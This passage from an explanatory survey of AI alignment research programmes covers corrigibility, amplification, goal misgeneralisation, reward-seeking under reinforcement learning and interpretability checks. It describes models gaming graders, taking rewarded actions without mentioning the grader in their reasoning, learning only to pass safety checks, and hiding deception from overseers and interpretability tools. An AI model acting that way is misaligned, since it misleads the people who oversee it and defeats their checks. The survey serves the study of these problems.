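| Interpretability | Tools and hypotheses | Nothing, since people study a system trained for another purpose | A way to fix the faults it reveals |

### Where one programme needs another

A reward learned from behaviour will contain errors, because no model of human mistakes is exactly right. People therefore need to be able to correct the machine that uses it, and the machine's uncertainty about the reward does not guarantee that they can. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, by Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, treats value learning and corrigibility as complements. Designers want a system to learn what people want, and to accept correction where its learning is incomplete. Corrigibility also needs value learning, or some substitute for it, because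 a shutdown button does not determine what the agent should do while it is running.

An approval-directed agent needs an overseer who can judge its actions. Byrnes expected in 2021 that training an agent on approval of its actions alone would produce a machine that wants praise. To avoid this, overseers would have to approve of "doing the right thing for the right reason", which requires seeing the machine's reasons, and he knew of no tool that would show them. Approval training therefore relies on amplification or debate when an action is hard to judge, and on interpretability when the motive matters.

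Amplification gives the overseer help from models, so those models must already be safe. Christiano proposed starting with a weak model trained to imitate a person or to act in ways that person would approve of. This is partly circular, because approval training needs amplification to strengthen the overseer, while amplification may need approval training to produce its models. The process can still work if each round starts from a model that people have checked.

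Byrnes was doubtful about building a tower in which each AI system supervises a slightly more capable one. He saw no good way for the systems to inspect one another, and he expected people's intentions to become distorted on the way up, as in a game of telephone. He also did not trust approval training to produce the system at the base. If imitation were safe enough to produce it, he thought, people could use imitation in simpler ways than building a tower on it.

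If a corrigible agent builds other agents, they may not be as safe as it is. For example, in STEM AI, one of Hubinger's eleven proposals, developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability to confirm that it thinks about nothing else. A model that knows little about people should be worse at deceiving them. But it could create a second model that does think about people, and the check on the first model would not cover the second. Hubinger notes that every scheme for inner alignment has this problem.

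A theory of reflection would help an agent decide which successors to trust. How urgently people need one depends on how long they keep designing the successors themselves. Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, wanted a solution that would last only until all contemporary thinking about AI was obsolete. Byrnes suggested stopgaps in case a system's goals drift before then. One is to keep old copies of the system and let them veto important decisions. Another is to build an agent that acts only on plans all its motives favour, and otherwise stops and waits for guidance.

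### Whether a system adopts its objective

Every programme except interpretability describes what a system should optimise or predict, and assumes that designers can produce a system that does so. Training may instead produce a system that shows *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, all with the coin at the end. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end both score 1,000, so the reward favours neither. If the designers move the coin in 100 levels, the agent that heads for the end misses up to 100 coins, and training starts to favour the agent that pursues the coin.

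This remedy fails if the unintended goal is to please the grader. An agent with that goal will go to the coin wherever the designers put it, because the grader rewards reaching the coin. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training examples cannot remove a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly, because the reward-seeker gets full marks on every example.

Developers also train modern models in several stages, and a goal learned in one stage may persist through the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a black diamond, then retrained copies to reach another, such as a red cross. Afterwards they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

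The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between objects before. Brown and Young gave each object a score and applied the Boltzmann model that IRL researchers use for people. For about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

The agents' earlier goals still influenced what they pursued after later training. An agent trained on diamonds and then on crosses tended to keep some preference for diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature less. An agent trained on red rings and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than if the first goal had been a different colour. Presumably it could already find the new goal by looking for red, so it had little reason to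 learn the shape.

These were small networks in a toy world. If language models learn in a similar way, the order of training matters a good deal.

### What reinforcement learning instils

The later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested sided with their grader more than the earlier ones did. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to start seeking reward.

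Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts during training, and in one attempt in 1,000 it begins by working out what the grader will reward. If every attempt is at the same kind of task, the model may soon become so good at it that thinking about the grader adds nothing. If the attempts cover 100 kinds of task, each specialised skill is practised in only 1,000 attempts, but the habit of thinking about the grader gets as much practice as before because it is useful in all 100.

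The post studies this effect with a toy model. On each task, the average reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, s is what it earns in those attempts, and l is what it earns in the others. Training increases p as long as s is larger than l, but it also increases l as the model gets better at the task. If l catches up quickly, reward-seeking stays rare. Adding tasks speeds up the growth of p if the habit carries over from one task to another, and does little for l if ordinary skills do not. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over.

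The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two types. It also assumes that reasoning about reward earns more reward at first. As a commenter noted, arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Variety in tasks should therefore favour useful general skills as well as undesirable ones, and the model cannot show which effect will be stronger in practice.

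Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument about more elaborate motives. A model that sought reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal would need extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. It would never use that reasoning during training, so the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving a model that pursues success in training for its own sake.

Experiments have given mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately built into four environments, one of which let them tamper with the reward. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it is better evidence that the effect is not universal than that it is rare.

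Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an ordinary training run at OpenAI. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking and other faults, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing but without this data. Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on tests unrelated to health. Prompts designed to make it misbehave also had less effect.

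Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach corrigibility as a disposition. However, graders also score most benchmarks, so a model that had become better at predicting what graders reward would improve on many of these benchmarks too, including tests far from its training data. The benchmark scores alone cannot show whether the model has become more honest or better at recognising when a grader rewards honesty.

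### Interpretability as a check on the rest

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals its motive. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took the action the grader would reward in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model took that action without mentioning the grader, though some of these cases may be coincidences.

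Højmark and colleagues' own method, which changes what copies of a model believe about the grader, does not depend on what the model writes. But researchers must retrain the model and guess beforehand whose approval it might be seeking. Interpretability could in principle show what a model is tracking without either step. It is the only one of these programmes that studies the system training actually produced, so its findings can count against any of the others. If interpretability showed that a supposedly approval-directed agent was planning around its overseer, a proof about approval-directed agents would not apply to it.

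Checking a model before release gives developers a second attempt, because they can discard a bad model and start again. Hubinger's overview calls this a "mulligan", a term from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Hubinger thought such a check could plausibly catch a model that had learned the wrong goal by accident, as the CoinRun agent did, but was much less likely to catch one that was trying to fool the tools.

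Developers could instead use the check during training to steer the model away from deception before it starts, but the model may learn only to pass the check, as with Google's accidental penalty. If they use the check only after training, the model may already have learned to deceive.

### Eleven combinations and four criteria

Hubinger compared eleven ways of fitting the programmes together. Five use amplification. The other six are based on debate, recursive reward modelling, reward models for narrow tasks, reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation, STEM AI, and *microscope AI*. In microscope AI, people study a predictive model to find out what it has learned, then make the decisions themselves. All eleven pair a training objective with some way of inspecting or testing the model, because training a model on a good objective does not ensure that the model adopts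 it.

"An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" judges each proposal by outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The last two criteria concern whether anyone would use the method. If a safe method is too expensive to run, or produces a system nobody wants, less careful developers will build advanced AI instead.

One proposal combines amplification with approval. A model answers questions, and a person working with copies of the model rates the answers. They also estimate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic. Training raises the rating and lowers the estimate. Hubinger calls the use of this estimate in training *relaxed adversarial training*.

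Outer alignment concerns whether people would be happy with a model that really pursued this objective. If the model imitated the team, its answers would ideally match those of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, and designers could choose and instruct those people. If the model instead optimized for approval, the tree would also contain models at every level, each optimizing for the approval of a person who consults the earlier model below it. Any of these models might game the ratings, so Hubinger thought it would be difficult to guarantee that the whole tree is safe.

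Inner alignment concerns whether a model acquires the objective it is trained on. Approval training has an advantage here because the model needs to aim only for a high rating on its current answer. Overseers can therefore look for short-sightedness, which may be easier to verify than the absence of deception. But approval training also directly rewards a model for fooling its overseers, so the model may hide facts or make its internals harder to read. However, an approval-trained model might give overseers more useful information than an imitator would, which would improve their checks.

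Training competitiveness depends on whether developers with a reasonable lead over their rivals could use the method without losing that lead. People usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so ratings may teach the model faster than examples do. But if the model's internals become hard to understand, it may rarely pass the safety check, and training could stall.

A training method is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. A model that seeks approval can propose ideas no person would have thought of, but it can also propose ideas that sound convincing and turn out to be useless. Developers will notice faults that show up quickly, but if the faults take years to appear, the system will look better than it is.

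A system optimised for approval is free to produce whatever earns it, and that freedom is the source of most of the system's advantages and most of the doubts about it. An imitator has less of that freedom, but its objective is easier to trust.

### From the programmes to current training

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for turning a model that predicts text into a useful assistant: supervised fine-tuning, preference training such as RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These are often applied over many rounds. Most of them resemble one of the older programmes, though not always because that programme directly influenced them.

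| Step | Closest programme | What developers left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Imitation | The choice of one trusted person to imitate |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Imitation | The requirement that a person wrote the examples |
| Preference training | Inverse reinforcement learning and approval-direction | Uncertainty about the reward, and long reflection before each rating |
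| AI judges that score answers | Amplification and recursive reward modelling | A person who splits each question and combines the answers |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | None, since this is ordinary RL with a reward that designers specify | Human judgment of each action |
| Training on traits such as openness to correction | Corrigibility | Proofs about the agent's incentives |
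| Inspection before release | Interpretability | The ambition to understand the whole network |

Suppose a model learns to repair software. In pretraining, it learns to predict code by millions of programmers, including careless ones, so the safety argument for imitating one trusted person no longer applies. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good repairs, many of them written by other models. This narrows the range of behaviour it imitates, but it may now be imitating a model rather than a person.

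Next, raters or AI judges compare pairs of repairs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This keeps the central idea of IRL, which is to infer from people's behaviour a reward they could not write down. The usual method then optimises a single estimate of that reward as if it were correct. In an assistance game, the model would have remained uncertain about the reward, and so would have had a reason to ask the programmer what the code was for. Christiano imagined an overseer who could spend hours considering an action, while a rater comparing two answers may spend minutes.

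Finally, the model works on problems with automatic tests and earns a reward when its code passes. Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards because people find it hard to write good ones. With verifiable rewards, developers go back to writing them, for tasks where that seems feasible. In mathematics, checking the final answer accurately shows whether that answer is correct, though not necessarily whether the reasoning is. In programming, the tests cover only a sample of what the user wants, so a model can pass them without solving the problem. Approval of each step, as in MONA, might prevent some of this but reduce performance.

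No step in Lambert's outline comes from the theory of reflective agents or from designs that make an agent neutral about how long it runs. Developers have mostly taken the parts of each programme that make a model more useful immediately. This is understandable because they can measure those gains in the next test, while the benefit of an agent that builds only obedient successors may not appear for years.

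### Dividing the problem by the evidence

The older programmes differ in the kind of agent they propose. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the subject differently, starting from the question of whether an AI system would refuse a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm. Testing this directly would be far too dangerous, so people have to predict the answer from the system's behaviour in safer situations.

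He breaks the task into four steps. Developers first make sure that the system follows instructions in situations where it could not do such harm. They then rule out that it is faking good behaviour there. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they can justifiably trust it in dangerous ones. Finally, they give it instructions that forbid the harm. Developers need to rule out faking before the third step because it would distort the evidence they rely on there. After that, the system may still surprise them, but not deliberately.

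Several programmes fit into these steps. Amplification and debate could help people judge whether a system has followed instructions, and interpretability could help reveal faking. The maze experiments and the work on training pressures are early attempts at the third step. IRL plays a much smaller role than it did in 2016, because Carlsmith expects good instructions to be the easiest part. The instructions only have to rule out certain kinds of harm, which requires much less than a full account of what people value.

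He sorts the available tools into behavioural science, which studies and controls what a system does, and transparency. Transparency covers interpretability, building agents from parts whose interactions people can follow, and replacing machine learning with something easier to understand. Amplification resembles building agents from such parts, since people can read the questions that pass between the models. MIRI's early work was closer to replacing machine learning.

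The first three of Carlsmith's four steps need major scientific progress, and he hopes that AI systems will do much of the research. People would then have to judge safety research done by systems whose motives they do not yet understand, so the plan depends on solving at least part of the oversight problem early.
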